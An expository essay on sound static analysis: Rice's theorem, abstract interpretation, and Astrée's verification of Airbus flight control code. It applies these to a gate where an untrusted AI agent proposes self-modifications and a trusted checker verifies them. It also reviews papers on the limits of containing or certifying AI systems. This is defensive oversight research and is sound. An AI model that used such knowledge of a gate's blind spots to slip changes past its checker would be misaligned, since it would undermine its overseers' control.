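# What sound static analysis of flight software implies for verifying AI-proposed self-modifications

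## What a sound checker can promise and what Rice's theorem forbids

Static analysis means working out facts about a program's behaviour from its text, without running it. It can cover every possible run at once, whereas a test examines only one. Its best-known success is in aviation, where the analyser Astrée proved that large Airbus flight control programs contain no run-time errors. These are operations with undefined or forbidden results, such as division by zero, overflow or an out-of-bounds array access. AI systems now propose changes to their own software, and somebody has to decide which changes to accept, preferably with a similarly strong guarantee.

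An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, permissions and control code that let the model act. The scaffold includes tool-calling code, which reads the model's output, picks out a tool's name and arguments, looks the name up in a list of permitted tools, and runs the tool. Suppose the agent finds that this code crashes on very long arguments and submits a forty-line patch to fix it. The patch is a self-modification, meaning a change that an AI system proposes to its own code, scaffold or weights, and the agent is the proposer. The gate is the whole procedure that accepts or rejects the patch, including any tests and human review, and the checker is the analyser or proof checker inside the gate. Whoever runs the gate wants to know that the patched code still never runs an unlisted tool, whatever text the model produces.

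Such cases are becoming common. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Linford's *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (2026) reports a share above 90 per cent of new code, citing the company's amended prospectus. Much of that code presumably has nothing to do with Claude's own scaffold or weights. At OpenAI, people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

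A checker evaluates a program against a stated property. The interesting properties are semantic, meaning they depend on what a program does, not on how it is written. "Never runs an unlisted tool" is semantic, while "Contains no call to the function exec" is syntactic, and anyone can check it by reading the text. A checker is sound if, under the stated assumptions, it never accepts a program that violates the property, and complete if it never rejects a program that satisfies it. A false alarm is a warning about an error that cannot occur. A checker that rejects a correct program because of a false alarm is incomplete, but it may still be sound.

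Soundness guarantees less than the word suggests, because it applies only to the property being checked. A checker that is sound for array bounds can correctly accept a patch that sends the user's passwords to a stranger, provided the patch never accesses an array out of bounds.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns the functions that programs compute, which are called partial because a program may run forever on some inputs and give no result. A property of these functions is non-trivial if some program computes a function that has it and some program computes a function that lacks it. For any non-trivial property, no algorithm that accepts the text of any program can always terminate and answer "yes" exactly when the function the program computes has that property.

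The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier theorem that no algorithm decides, for every program M and input i, whether M halts on i. Given such an algorithm, one could write a program D that takes a program's text as input, uses the algorithm to check whether that program halts when run on its own text, then loops forever if the program halts and halts if it does not. D would then halt on its own text exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so no such algorithm exists.

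Rice's theorem follows by reduction, that is, by showing that a decider for P would also decide halting:

1. Consider the function that is undefined on every input, and assume that it lacks P. (If it has P, run the argument for "not P" instead. An algorithm that decides one decides the other.)
2. Pick a program Q whose function has P. One exists, because P is non-trivial.
3. Given M and i, write a new program N. On input x, N first runs M on i, throws the result away, and then runs Q on x.
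4. If M halts on i, N computes the same function as Q, which has P. If M runs forever, N never reaches Q and computes the function that is undefined everywhere, which lacks P.
5. A decider for P, given the text of N, would therefore reveal whether M halts on i. No algorithm can do that for every M and i, so no decider for P exists.

Nobody has to run N. Writing it down takes a few mechanical steps, and the supposed decider does the rest.

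Rice's theorem as stated does not cover run-time errors, because it concerns the function a program computes, and two programs can compute the same function even though only one of them reads past the end of an array. The same construction still shows that freedom from run-time errors is undecidable. Suppose a program simulates M on i inside an interpreter that cannot itself fail, and then divides by zero. It reaches the division if and only if M halts on i. Replacing the division with a call to an unlisted tool extends the result to the tool-calling patch.

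### Three ways around it

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that always terminates, works for all programs, and is right both when it accepts a program and when it rejects one. It does not rule out a procedure that lacks one of these properties. For example, a search that alternates among all possible inputs, running the program a few steps at a time on each, will eventually find a run-time error if there is one. But it runs forever on a correct program, so it is poorly suited to approving modifications. The theorem also does not apply to single programs, so an engineer may find a proof for one patch and a quite different proof for the next.

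For a checker that has to return a verdict on every patch, there are three practical ways out.

The checker can answer "proved" or "not proved" instead of yes or no. "Not proved" covers both faulty programs and correct ones that the checker could not prove correct. For example, a proof may be easy if the agent's patch looks up permitted tools in a fixed table. But if the patch rebuilds the table from strings at run time, the checker may be unable to determine the table's contents and may reject a harmless patch.

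The gate can also restrict the programs it admits. It might require that every loop have a fixed upper limit on its iterations and that no function call itself. These rules are syntactic, so Rice's theorem does not prevent the checker from enforcing them, and they exclude many programs that are hard to analyse. The proposer has to rewrite or drop any useful change that does not fit the rules.

The third way is to bound the behaviour being checked. A checker can decide whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. If the input is always L bits long and the program always halts, a checker can try all 2^L inputs. In principle, bounding avoids undecidability for every physical computer, because a machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. In practice, this rarely helps by itself, because one megabit of memory allows about 2^1,000,000 states. A bounded check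 also doesn't show what happens beyond the bound.

These can be combined, and a gate for self-modifications would probably use all three.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects every patch never accepts a bad one. The practical question is how many good patches a sound gate accepts. Rice's theorem implies that a sound, always-terminating checker for an undecidable property rejects infinitely many correct programs. If it rejected only finitely many, adding them as a list of exceptions would produce a decider, which the theorem rules out. But those infinitely many programs may all be ones that no proposer would have reason to write, and for any given correct program, some sound checker accepts it. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the share of useful patches that a sound gate can accept. That share has to be measured for each gate, on patches that people actually want.

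### What the theorem means for AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that no program can reliably contain a superintelligence. The paper defines a function Harm(R, D), which decides whether program R will harm humans when run on input D, and a function Control(R, D), which allows the run if and only if it will not. It then constructs a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I and then harms people. Because T has no contact with the outside world, HaltHarm does harm exactly if T halts on I. A working Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. To extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine and that its input is as complex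 as the state of the world.

They also reject the reply that formal verification succeeds by restricting programs and inputs, because they think machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change cannot operate within such restrictions. At best, that leaves a checker with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate.

The proof is correct, but the definition of control does a lot of the work. Control has to allow every harmless run, which builds completeness into the meaning of containment. An engineer who will put up with false alarms needs much less. For the same reason the "positive error rate" is less alarming than it sounds, since all the errors can fall on the side of rejection, and a sound checker never accepts a violation of the property it was built for. (Whether anyone can write down "harms humans" as such a property is a separate and harder matter.)

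The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but disputes how far it applies. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers can reason about a particular program even though no method works for all programs. The reply also addresses the assumption that a superintelligence runs arbitrary programs, arguing that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. It concedes that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice.

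CSER seems clearly right about the mathematics. Its design advice is harder to follow in 2026, because a coding agent with access to a command shell routinely executes arbitrary subroutines, and most of its value comes from doing so. A designer can still keep the code between the model and its tools small and regular, so that a checker can examine that code without having to predict what the model, or the scripts it writes, will compute.

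Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, turn the same advice into a method of construction. A designer starts with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and a set of operations that provably preserve it. Anything built from these in finitely many steps also has the property, so the finished system does not have to be analysed from scratch. Their main example is halting. One layer of a neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, and so does any finite stack of layers. A language model may halt on every call, but an agent that keeps calling it until a stop signal appears may never halt, so they add a counter that forces the loop to end. For properties of outputs, they propose a filter in which a judge function examines each output and the system replaces any that fails with a default that is sure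 to pass.

The permission check in the tool-calling code is such a filter, with "run nothing" as the default. It works because it is easy to check whether something is on a list. For alignment in general, the filter moves the whole difficulty into the judge function, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. They also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties of a system decidable, but this is true only if the inputs are bounded. For example, a program can take a number n, run another program M on a fixed input i for n steps, and output 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 is still the halting problem.

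*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure for verifying alignment over an unbounded range of inputs can be sound, complete and tractable all at once, where tractable means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. One of its two supporting theorems combines Rice's theorem, which it applies to architectures that can carry out any computation, with the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks, a standard kind of neural network. NP-completeness means that no polynomial-time method is both sound and complete unless P = NP. Deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so for them Agarwal relies on the NP-completeness result.

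The other theorem concerns the limited evidence available to a tractable verifier, which can query only finitely many inputs. A misaligned system might agree with an aligned one on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 whenever the number exceeds a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values. If the verifier queries no input in that range, it cannot distinguish the two classifiers, and a sound verifier must reject both. With n queries, a sound verifier can be forced to reject aligned classifiers across an interval of thresholds at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide.

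This is a good argument about testing, but it does not apply to static analysis. An analyser can read θ in the classifier's text and compare it with 0.05 without making any queries. The trilemma survives the objection because the theorem about computation already establishes that a sound and complete analyser is intractable, which is logically equivalent to saying that a sound and tractable one is incomplete.

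An experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Agarwal trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square region, then checked it with interval bound propagation, a sound method that passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. The method certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the region but was inconclusive on larger ones. Agarwal attributes the shortfall to the theorem about finite queries. That seems mistaken, because the method uses the network's weights and certifies infinitely many inputs in one pass. It is more likely that the computed ranges were too loose. The network may also have violated the bound, since it was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points.

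On Agarwal's account, any two of soundness, completeness and tractability can be achieved together in some setting. Exhaustive solvers are sound and complete on bounded networks but can take exponential time. (Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete checker for unrestricted programs, however long it runs.) Scoring a system against a proxy, such as a reward threshold, is fast and rejects no system that meets the proxy, but it is unsound. Agarwal places current alignment evaluations in this category. Bound propagation is sound and tractable but incomplete.

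Flight software verification gives up completeness too. Abstract interpretation, the theory behind Astrée, does so by design, so an analyser based on it will always fail to prove some correct programs correct. Airbus needed verdicts only on its own control programs, which are similar enough that an analyser can be made precise on the whole family.

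## How an abstract interpreter reaches a sound verdict

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977. An abstract interpreter runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, such as "x is between 0 and 100", instead of on the values themselves. Each description is an over-approximation, which means it covers every value the variable can take at that point and perhaps some that it cannot. If none of the covered values would cause an error, no real run can cause one there.

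A short program in C is enough to show the whole method:

```
x = 0;
while (x < 100)
    x = x + 2;
y = 1 / (x - 101);
```

The loop stops when x reaches 100, so the last line divides 1 by −1. If x were 101 there, the program would divide by zero. A reader can see that this never happens, because x is always even, but an analyser has to prove it mechanically.

### Reachable states and abstract domains

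A state is a position in the program together with a value for every variable. The reachable states are the smallest set that contains every starting state and, for each state in the set, every state the program can move to next. At the loop head, the point just before each test of x < 100, the reachable values of x are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100.

We can find the reachable states of this program by running it. No algorithm can find them for every program, because whether a program has run-time errors is undecidable, so an analyser computes a larger set that contains them and is easier to describe.

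An abstract interpreter's abstract domain is the kind of description it uses for sets of values. A simple and useful domain for numbers is intervals, written [a, b], where either bound may be infinite. A special empty interval marks points in the program that no run reaches. The concretization function, γ, turns a description into the set it stands for, so γ([0, 3]) is {0, 1, 2, 3}. An interval takes only two numbers to store, but it cannot represent gaps. The best interval for the even numbers from 0 to 100 is [0, 100], which also includes 50 odd numbers.

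Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues point out in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* that describing a program by its set of reachable states also loses information, because the set does not record the order in which the states occur. Order matters for the tool-calling patch, whose code must always check permission before it runs a tool. To make this provable, a designer could have the code store the result of the check in a variable, so that running a tool without permission becomes a distinct state.

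### Transfer functions and joins

The analyser has a transfer function for each operation, which takes the description before the operation and returns the description after it. Adding 2 to [a, b] gives [a + 2, b + 2]. Subtracting [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c]. The test x < 100 keeps only the part of x's interval up to 99, since x is an integer.

A transfer function is sound if its result covers every concrete result. If f is the real operation and f# its transfer function, then for every description d,

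f(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(f#(d)),

where f(γ(d)) is the set of results from applying f to each value that d covers. Suppose a careless designer defined subtraction as [a − c, b − d]. Subtracting [0, 2] from [0, 2] would then give [0, 0], although 0 − 2 is −2. An analyser with this mistake could miss real errors.

A sound transfer function can still be imprecise. *Analyzing Program Analyses* (Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato) gives the example of x + x × (−1), which is always 0. If x is in [1, 2], evaluating the expression one operation at a time gives [1, 2] + [−2, −1], which is [−1, 1]. The intervals do not record that both occurrences of x have the same value.

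The soundness condition is precise enough for a machine to check, so it matters less who wrote the transfer function. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), a language model proposes a transfer function for an operation and abstract domain supplied by the user, and a symbolic verifier checks it against the soundness condition. If the function fails, the model receives a counterexample and a score for how far the function is from being sound, then tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The resulting functions performed about as well as handwritten ones for common non-linear operations. This is a small version of a gate for self-modifications, in which an untrusted model proposes changes and a trusted verifier checks them.

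At a branch, the analyser follows one side with the values that satisfy the condition and the other side with the remaining values. It then joins the two results into one description that covers both. For intervals, the join of [a, b] and [c, d] runs from the smaller lower bound to the larger upper bound. If one side sets x to 0 and the other sets it to 10, the join is [0, 10].

Giacobazzi and colleagues show that joins do not cause the loss of precision. If x can be only 0 or 10, the join gives [0, 10], which is already the best interval for the set {0, 10}. Precision is lost later, when an assignment or a test acts on the values between them. For example, the analyzer treats a test for x = 5 as one that could succeed, even though x is never 5.

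### Loops, widening and narrowing

A run can reach the loop head either from the first line or from the end of the loop body. So if X is the interval at the loop head, one pass of the analysis computes

F(X) = [0, 0] ⊔ ((X ⊓ (−∞, 99]) + [2, 2]),

where ⊔ is the join and ⊓ is the intersection. The analyser needs an interval X such that F(X) lies inside X. Such an interval contains the starting value, and no pass through the loop leads out of it, so it holds every time execution reaches the loop head. A statement with this property is an invariant. The smallest suitable X is a fixpoint of F, meaning that F(X) = X.

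The obvious way to find one is to apply F repeatedly, starting from the empty interval. This gives [0, 0], [0, 2], [0, 4] and so on, and the sequence settles after 52 different intervals. With a limit of a billion instead of 100, it would take about half a billion. For a loop that adds 2 forever, the sequence would never settle.

A widening operator forces the sequence to stop growing. It takes the previous description and the new one and returns a description that covers both. If a bound has moved outwards, the standard widening for intervals replaces it with infinity; otherwise, it keeps the bound. Each bound can jump to infinity only once, so the search ends after a few passes, whatever the loop's limit and even if the program never halts.

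Widening usually produces an interval that is wider than necessary. Narrowing then recovers some precision by applying F again and using the result to replace infinite bounds with finite ones. This is safe because every value that reaches the loop head is either the starting value or the result of one pass through the loop from an earlier value, so if an interval covers all the reachable values, the interval that F computes from it does too. The standard narrowing never changes finite bounds, so it also terminates.

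In the example, the analysis takes three passes:

| Interval at the loop head | After the test x < 100 | After adding 2 | Joined with the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [2, 2] | [0, 2] |
| [0, +∞), by widening | [0, 99] | [2, 101] | [0, 101] |
| [0, 101], by narrowing | [0, 99] | [2, 101] | [0, 101] |

In the last row, the result equals the interval at the loop head, so the analysis has found a fixpoint. The program exits the loop only when x is at least 100, so the interval for x at the division is [100, 101].

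Narrowing does not always work this well. Suppose the loop runs forever and adds 2 only if x is below 100 and a sensor reads "on". On the other passes x keeps its value, so a pass from [0, +∞) gives [0, +∞) again, and narrowing cannot improve it. The analyser therefore finds no upper bound on x, even though [0, 101] is a valid invariant. It loses this precision because it uses widening to guarantee that the analysis terminates.

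Widening can also produce a looser result from a tighter starting interval. Cousot and Cousot (1992), in *Comparing the Galois Connection and Widening/Narrowing Approaches to Abstract Interpretation*, note that widening [0, 1] with [0, 2] gives [0, +∞), whereas widening [0, 2] with [0, 2] gives [0, 2]. Anyone running a gate can therefore expect a harmless edit, even one that narrows a variable's range, to sometimes set off a new alarm.

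### A false alarm and its cure

At the division, x is in [100, 101], so x − 101 is in [−1, 0]. That interval includes 0, so the analyser raises a false alarm about a possible division by zero.

Widening does not cause the imprecision here, because the slow iteration without it also ends at [0, 101]. The analysis loses precision at the test x < 100. Only the even numbers from 0 to 98 actually pass the test, but the interval after it is [0, 99]. This interval includes 99, a value x never takes, and adding 2 to it gives 101. Giacobazzi and colleagues analyse a similar loop, which starts at 9 and subtracts 2 while x is positive. It ends with x equal to −1, but intervals can show only that x is in [−1, 0], with or without widening. They attribute the lost precision to a "hole" between reachable values at the point where the test divides them.

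We can fix this by adding a second domain that can express the missing fact. The parity domain has descriptions for "even", "odd", "either" and "unreachable". Its transfer functions are the usual rules of parity, such as even plus even is even. Since x starts at 0 and the loop adds 2, x is even at the loop head.

An analyser that uses both domains can pass information between them after each step. This is called a reduced product. The test x < 100 now leaves an even number in [0, 99], which the analyser tightens to [0, 98]. Adding 2 gives [2, 100], the interval at the loop head becomes [0, 100], and the interval after the loop is [100, 100]. The divisor is then exactly −1, so the analyser no longer raises the alarm.

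Parity alone would have been enough for this division, because an even number minus 101 is odd and so cannot be 0. But only the intervals can show that x + 2 never overflows, because parity puts no limit on the size of x.

Running the two analyses separately and comparing their results at the end is sound but weaker. Suppose the program next sets z to 0 if x equals 101 and to 2 otherwise, and then divides by z. The interval analysis cannot rule out x = 101, so it gives [0, 2] for z. The parity analysis can rule it out, but records only that z is even. Since zero is consistent with both results, the analyser raises another false alarm. With the reduced product, x is exactly 100 before the test, so z can only be 2.

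*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) lists three causes of false alarms and a remedy for each. If a transfer function is too coarse, a designer can rewrite it. If widening has lost a bound that the domain could express, a different iteration strategy may keep it. If the domain cannot express the necessary fact, as intervals cannot express that a number is even, someone has to add a new domain.

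### What an acceptance depends on

The soundness of the whole analysis follows by induction from the soundness of its steps. The first description covers every starting state. If the descriptions cover every state that a run can reach in n steps, the soundness condition ensures that they also cover every state it can reach in n + 1. This argument is the same for a program of four lines or a hundred thousand, and nobody has to work out how distant parts of the program interact.

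The verdict's soundness also doesn't depend on how the analyser found its loop invariant. Once it has [0, 101], one pass confirms that the interval contains the starting value and that the loop never leads out of it. A faulty widening operator might produce a useless interval or make the search run forever, but this check would still catch an interval that left out a reachable value. The check would be just as reliable if a language model guessed the invariant.

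An analyser that makes this check can miss an error because of a mistake in a transfer function, in a join, or in the comparison that decides whether one description lies inside another. It can also miss one because its model of the machine or its surroundings is wrong. On typical hardware, adding 1 to a signed 8-bit number that holds 127 gives −128. An analyser that used ordinary arithmetic would compute 128 and could miss a negative array index. Blanchet and colleagues note that ESC, a program-proving tool, is unsound with respect to this kind of wrap-around. Both the program and the analyser also round floating-point results, so the analyser has to round its bounds outwards.

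Inputs are easier to handle safely, because it is always sound to assume more of them than can actually occur. Bertrane and colleagues suggest treating a voltage reading as any value that its hardware register can hold. Similarly, an analysis of the agent's tool-calling code can treat the model's output as any string. A proof under that assumption holds however the model behaves, provided that the model can affect the code only through its output.

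### Why no domain suits every program

Adding parity worked for one program, but a loop that adds 3 would need a domain for remainders after division by 3, and other programs need facts that relate several variables. Giacobazzi and colleagues describe a loop that lowers x from 9 to 0 while raising y from 0. Intervals can show only that y ends at 0 or more. Octagons, which bound the sums and differences of pairs of variables, show that y ends at exactly 9, but they raise the same false alarm as intervals on the even-number loop.

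This process has no end, because any sound analyser that always terminates fails to verify some correct programs. Giacobazzi and colleagues call a domain complete for a program if the analysis, without widening, gives the best description of the true result that the domain can express. They prove that every domain an analyser could use, except two trivial ones, is incomplete for infinitely many programs. One trivial domain describes every set exactly, so it does not simplify the original problem. The other can only describe a result as "anything", which is always true but proves nothing. They also show that no procedure can list exactly the programs for which a given non-trivial domain is complete. The designer of a gate therefore cannot compute in advance which patches will be free of false alarms.

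Whether a domain is complete for a program also depends on how the program is written. A domain that records only whether a number is positive, negative or zero can show that y × z is positive when y = 2 and z = 3. But it can show nothing about y × (z − 1) + y, which equals y × z, because it can't determine the sign of a positive number minus 1. This is partly good news for a gate, since a proposer whose correct patch fails can often rewrite it in a form the checker can handle.

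Some domains do cover infinitely many programs. Cousot and Cousot consider loops that count upwards from n1 to n2 in steps of 1. Interval analysis with widening and narrowing finds the exact invariant, [n1, n2], for every choice of n1 and n2. A finite domain could give the same answer for any one of these programs, but no finite domain works for all of them, because it would contain only finitely many intervals.

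Cousot (2000) shows in *Partial Completeness of Abstract Fixpoint Checking* that a terminating analysis proves a correct program satisfies a property exactly when the domain can express an invariant strong enough to imply that property. A domain for a single program therefore needs only two descriptions. For the even-number loop and its division, "x is even" and "x is anything" would be enough.

Any finite class of programs has a domain precise enough to prove every correct program in it. Each correct program has a suitable invariant, namely its set of reachable states. A designer could put these invariants and all their intersections into a single domain. The domain would still be finite, so the analysis would terminate without widening. Blanchet and colleagues cite this result as the theoretical starting point for Astrée.

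Taken literally, the result has little practical use, because a domain built this way is a table of finished proofs. Cousot likewise says that finding the right abstraction amounts to proving the program correct. He concludes that the process can't be fully automated for programs with infinitely many states, and that some human help is ultimately necessary. The first conclusion follows from undecidability, but the second now looks too strong. Undecidability rules out a method that always succeeds, for people as well as machines. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* already uses a language model for part of the inventive work, although the user still has to supply the domain.

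A gate also has to check patches that nobody had seen when its designers chose the domains, and the finite-class result guarantees nothing about those patches. Domains designed for old programs will work on new ones only if the new programs need the same kinds of invariant, which is much more likely if the old and new programs all belong to one narrow family.

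## How Astrée reached zero false alarms on Airbus flight control software

A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris started building Astrée in November 2001. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, from the same school, reports that two years later Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 has no run-time errors. The program is 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10 to 20 per cent of a program's basic operations. Astrée raised none on the A340 software, largely because Airbus's control programs are so alike and the team kept adjusting the analyser until it fitted them.

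### The program family

Engineers specify the control laws as block diagrams, and a tool translates most of the diagrams into C. Blanchet and colleagues give the form that every program in the family takes:

```
initialise the state variables
loop forever
    read the inputs
    compute the outputs and the new state
    write the outputs
    wait for the next clock tick
```

A tick occurs about every 10 milliseconds. A configuration file gives the range of each input, such as a sensor reading, and limits a run to 3,600,000 ticks, or ten hours at that rate. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, link this limit to the longest mission an aircraft can fly.

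Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (2005), list what the C code may contain. The analyser accepts pointers, arrays, floating-point arithmetic and forward jumps. It excludes dynamic memory allocation, unbounded recursion, backward jumps and calls to the C libraries. Each restriction makes the analysis easier in a specific way:

| Restriction | What the analyser gains |
|---|---|
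| No dynamic memory allocation | It knows every variable in advance and can keep a description of each. |
| No unbounded recursion | It can analyse a function afresh at every call, using the values at that call, and still finish. |
| No backward jumps | Code repeats only inside explicit loops, so it knows where it needs an invariant. |
| Fixed schedule | It has one order of execution to consider. |
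| Declared input ranges | It has a starting bound for everything the program computes from its inputs. |
| Cap on clock ticks | It can bound any quantity that grows by a limited amount per tick. |

The code is also easier to analyse because it is generated automatically from a small library of components. Loops are short, and the same patterns recur throughout the program, so one improvement to the analyser helps in many places.

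But the generator also has habits that make analysis harder. Where a programmer would write a test and put the actions inside it, the generator often stores the result of the test in a Boolean variable and uses it much later. For example:

```
B = (X == 0);
if (!B) Y = 1 / X;
```

An analyser that tracks B and X separately cannot prove that X is non-zero when B is false. The team therefore added a domain of decision trees, which describes the numeric variables separately for each combination of Boolean values. The number of combinations doubles with every Boolean, and some groups of related variables contained 36 Booleans, which made the analysis far too slow. The team limited each group to three Booleans, which turned out to be precise enough.

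Blanchet and colleagues had to analyse the code as it was. They couldn't even ask for a library function to be replaced with an equivalent that was easier to analyse. The designer of a gate for self-modifications can require the proposer to write code that the checker can analyse more easily.

### Starting from a program that works

The team began with a simple interval analyser and a program from the family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm was false and look for its cause in the analyser. They traced a sample alarm backwards through the program to the point where the analysis had lost a fact it needed, improved the analyser there, and ran it again. A range that is too wide spreads to everything the program computes from it, so one improvement typically removed dozens of alarms, sometimes hundreds.

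Ten years of operation doesn't prove a program correct, so the team could have been wrong to presume that the alarms were false. But they removed alarms by making the analysis more precise, and a sound analyser can't lose a true alarm that way. Suppressing the alarms they believed to be false could have hidden a real error. The method needs code that is already trusted, and a new patch from an agent has no ten-year record, so the designers of a gate would have to refine their checker on older code of the same kind.

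### The rate limiter and octagons

A rate limiter makes an output follow an input without changing too fast. The loop below is equivalent to an example from Cousot and colleagues. Y starts at 0:

```
while (1) {
    X = input;         /* from -128 to 128 */
    D = max_change;    /* from 0 to 16 */
    S = Y;             /* the previous output */
    R = X - S;         /* the change needed to reach X */
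    if (R >= D)        /* too far up: rise by D only */
        Y = S + D;
    else if (R <= -D)  /* too far down: fall by D only */
        Y = S - D;
    else               /* close enough: follow the input */
        Y = X;
}
```

Y can never exceed 128, because the program adds D to the old output S only if the result is no greater than X. Interval analysis cannot prove this. If Y is between −M and M at the loop head, then so is S, and the analysis computes an upper bound of M + 16 for S + D. The next pass gives M + 32, and the bound keeps growing.

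The missing fact is that R = X − S. Octagons only bound sums and differences of two variables, so they cannot express this three-variable equation exactly, but they can express that R + S is between −128 and 128. When the program adds D, R is at least D and therefore at least 0, so S is at most 128 and the new Y is at most 144. The case where it subtracts D is symmetrical. So any range from −M to M is stable if M is at least 144.

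Astrée reports a range of −261 to 261. Its widening moves a growing bound through a list of preset thresholds instead of straight to infinity, and here it stopped at one above 144. The reported range is about twice as wide as the true one but narrow enough to rule out an overflow.

The time needed for an octagon grows with the cube of the number of variables, so a single octagon over 10,000 variables is impractical. Astrée instead builds a small octagon for each block of code, covering the variables that the block adds, subtracts or compares. On the 2003 program this produced 2,600 octagons with about four variables each, and only 400 of them improved the result. A poor choice of variables can make the analysis less precise but not unsound. The team could therefore run a full analysis overnight, save the list of useful octagons, and reuse it the next day even if the program had changed. This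 cut the analysis time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes. A gate that checks many small changes to the same code could also reuse a saved list.

### The digital filter and ellipsoids

A digital filter smooths a signal by combining each new input with earlier outputs. Blanchet and colleagues noticed that their analyser found no bounds at all for variables in code like this:

```
X1 = a*X - b*Y + t;
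Y = X;
X = X1;
```

Here X is the latest output, Y is the one before it, t comes from the new input, and a and b are constants. Suppose a = 1.5, b = 0.7 and t is between −1 and 1. If X and Y are between −M and M, interval analysis bounds the new X by 1.5M + 0.7M + 1, which is more than twice M. The bound grows on every pass, so no finite interval is stable, even though the real filter's output stays bounded.

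Octagons fail too. Each pass rotates the set of possible pairs (X, Y) and shrinks it slightly, so some corner of the octagon always ends up outside the old outline. An ellipse has no corners, and one with the right proportions stays inside itself. To find it, consider the quantity

Q = X² − aXY + bY².

If t is 0, one pass replaces X with aX − bY and Y with X, and the new value of Q is

(aX − bY)² − a(aX − bY)X + bX² = b(X² − aXY + bY²).

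So each pass multiplies Q by b, which shrinks it if b is between 0 and 1. If also a² < 4b, then Q is positive everywhere except at the origin and √Q behaves like a distance, so adding t increases √Q by at most |t|. Suppose Q is at most k before the pass and |t| is at most T. Afterwards √Q is at most √(bk) + T, and this is no more than √k whenever

k ≥ (T / (1 − √b))².

Blanchet and colleagues prove this condition. With the numbers above, k is about 37.5, and X stays between −13.8 and 13.8 forever if the starting values are inside the ellipse.

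The team found the general form by studying a few examples by hand, then built a domain that works for any suitable a and b. Astrée now recognises the pattern automatically, even in parts of the program the team had not inspected.

Cousot and colleagues point out that even if a user supplies the correct range for every filter output, the interval domain cannot use it, because no interval is stable from one pass to the next. The same would apply to a gate that accepts certificates, meaning proofs or other evidence that the proposer supplies with a modification. A true claim about the program would help little if the gate's checker had no way to express why the claim stays true.

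### Rounding errors and the clock

The algebra above is about real numbers, but the program uses floating-point numbers, whose limited precision can cause large errors. *Varieties of Static Analyzers* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) gives an example program that computes (x + 1) − (x − 1) for x = 1,125,899,973,951,488, storing the two bracketed results in single precision. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728. If x is smaller by one, it prints 0.

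Astrée treats each floating-point operation as the exact operation plus an unknown error, and bounds that error using the rules of the floating-point standard. For example, (x + y) + z becomes x + y + z + ε₁ + ε₂, where ε₁ is at most a tiny fraction of |x + y| plus a tiny constant, and ε₂ has a similar bound for the second addition. The domains can then work with real numbers, for which their algebra is valid. For the filter, the errors make the ellipse shrink slightly less on each pass.

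The analyser also rounds its own bounds outwards, so an interval that is exactly stable in theory may fail the final check on a loop because the recomputed interval comes out slightly larger. Blanchet and colleagues solve this by enlarging the intervals a little more than necessary during the search and leaving out the extra margin in the final check.

Some computations have no stable range, however good the domain. Cousot and colleagues give the example

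B = B − (2B − A − X) × 0.005,

which makes the new B a weighted average of B, A and X. All three start between −20 and 20, and so do any new inputs, so with exact arithmetic B would never leave that range. With rounding, the bound can grow by a factor of up to 1.00000011921 on every tick. This is where the cap on ticks is needed. After 3,600,000 ticks, 20 has grown to about 30.7, so B stays within that bound for the whole run. An earlier and simpler clock domain did the same for counters, such as one that measures how long someone has held down a button.

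The result depends heavily on the cap on running time. For a similar averaging program with inputs between −1 and 1, *Varieties of Static Analyzers* gives a bound of 1.7 for a run of 10 hours, 215 for 100 hours and 2 × 10²³ for 1,000 hours. An agent's scaffold might run for months, so its designers would have to restart it regularly for a proof to rely on such a cap.

### From 1,200 alarms to none

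Blanchet and colleagues started with an analyser that raised 1,200 false alarms on the 132,000-line program. By their 2003 paper, they had reduced this to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. The invariant for the main loop would be impractical to write by hand. It took up 4.5 megabytes of text and contained about 82,000 assertions, 1,900 of them ellipsoidal. It used more than 16,000 floating-point constants, of which at most 550 appear in the program.

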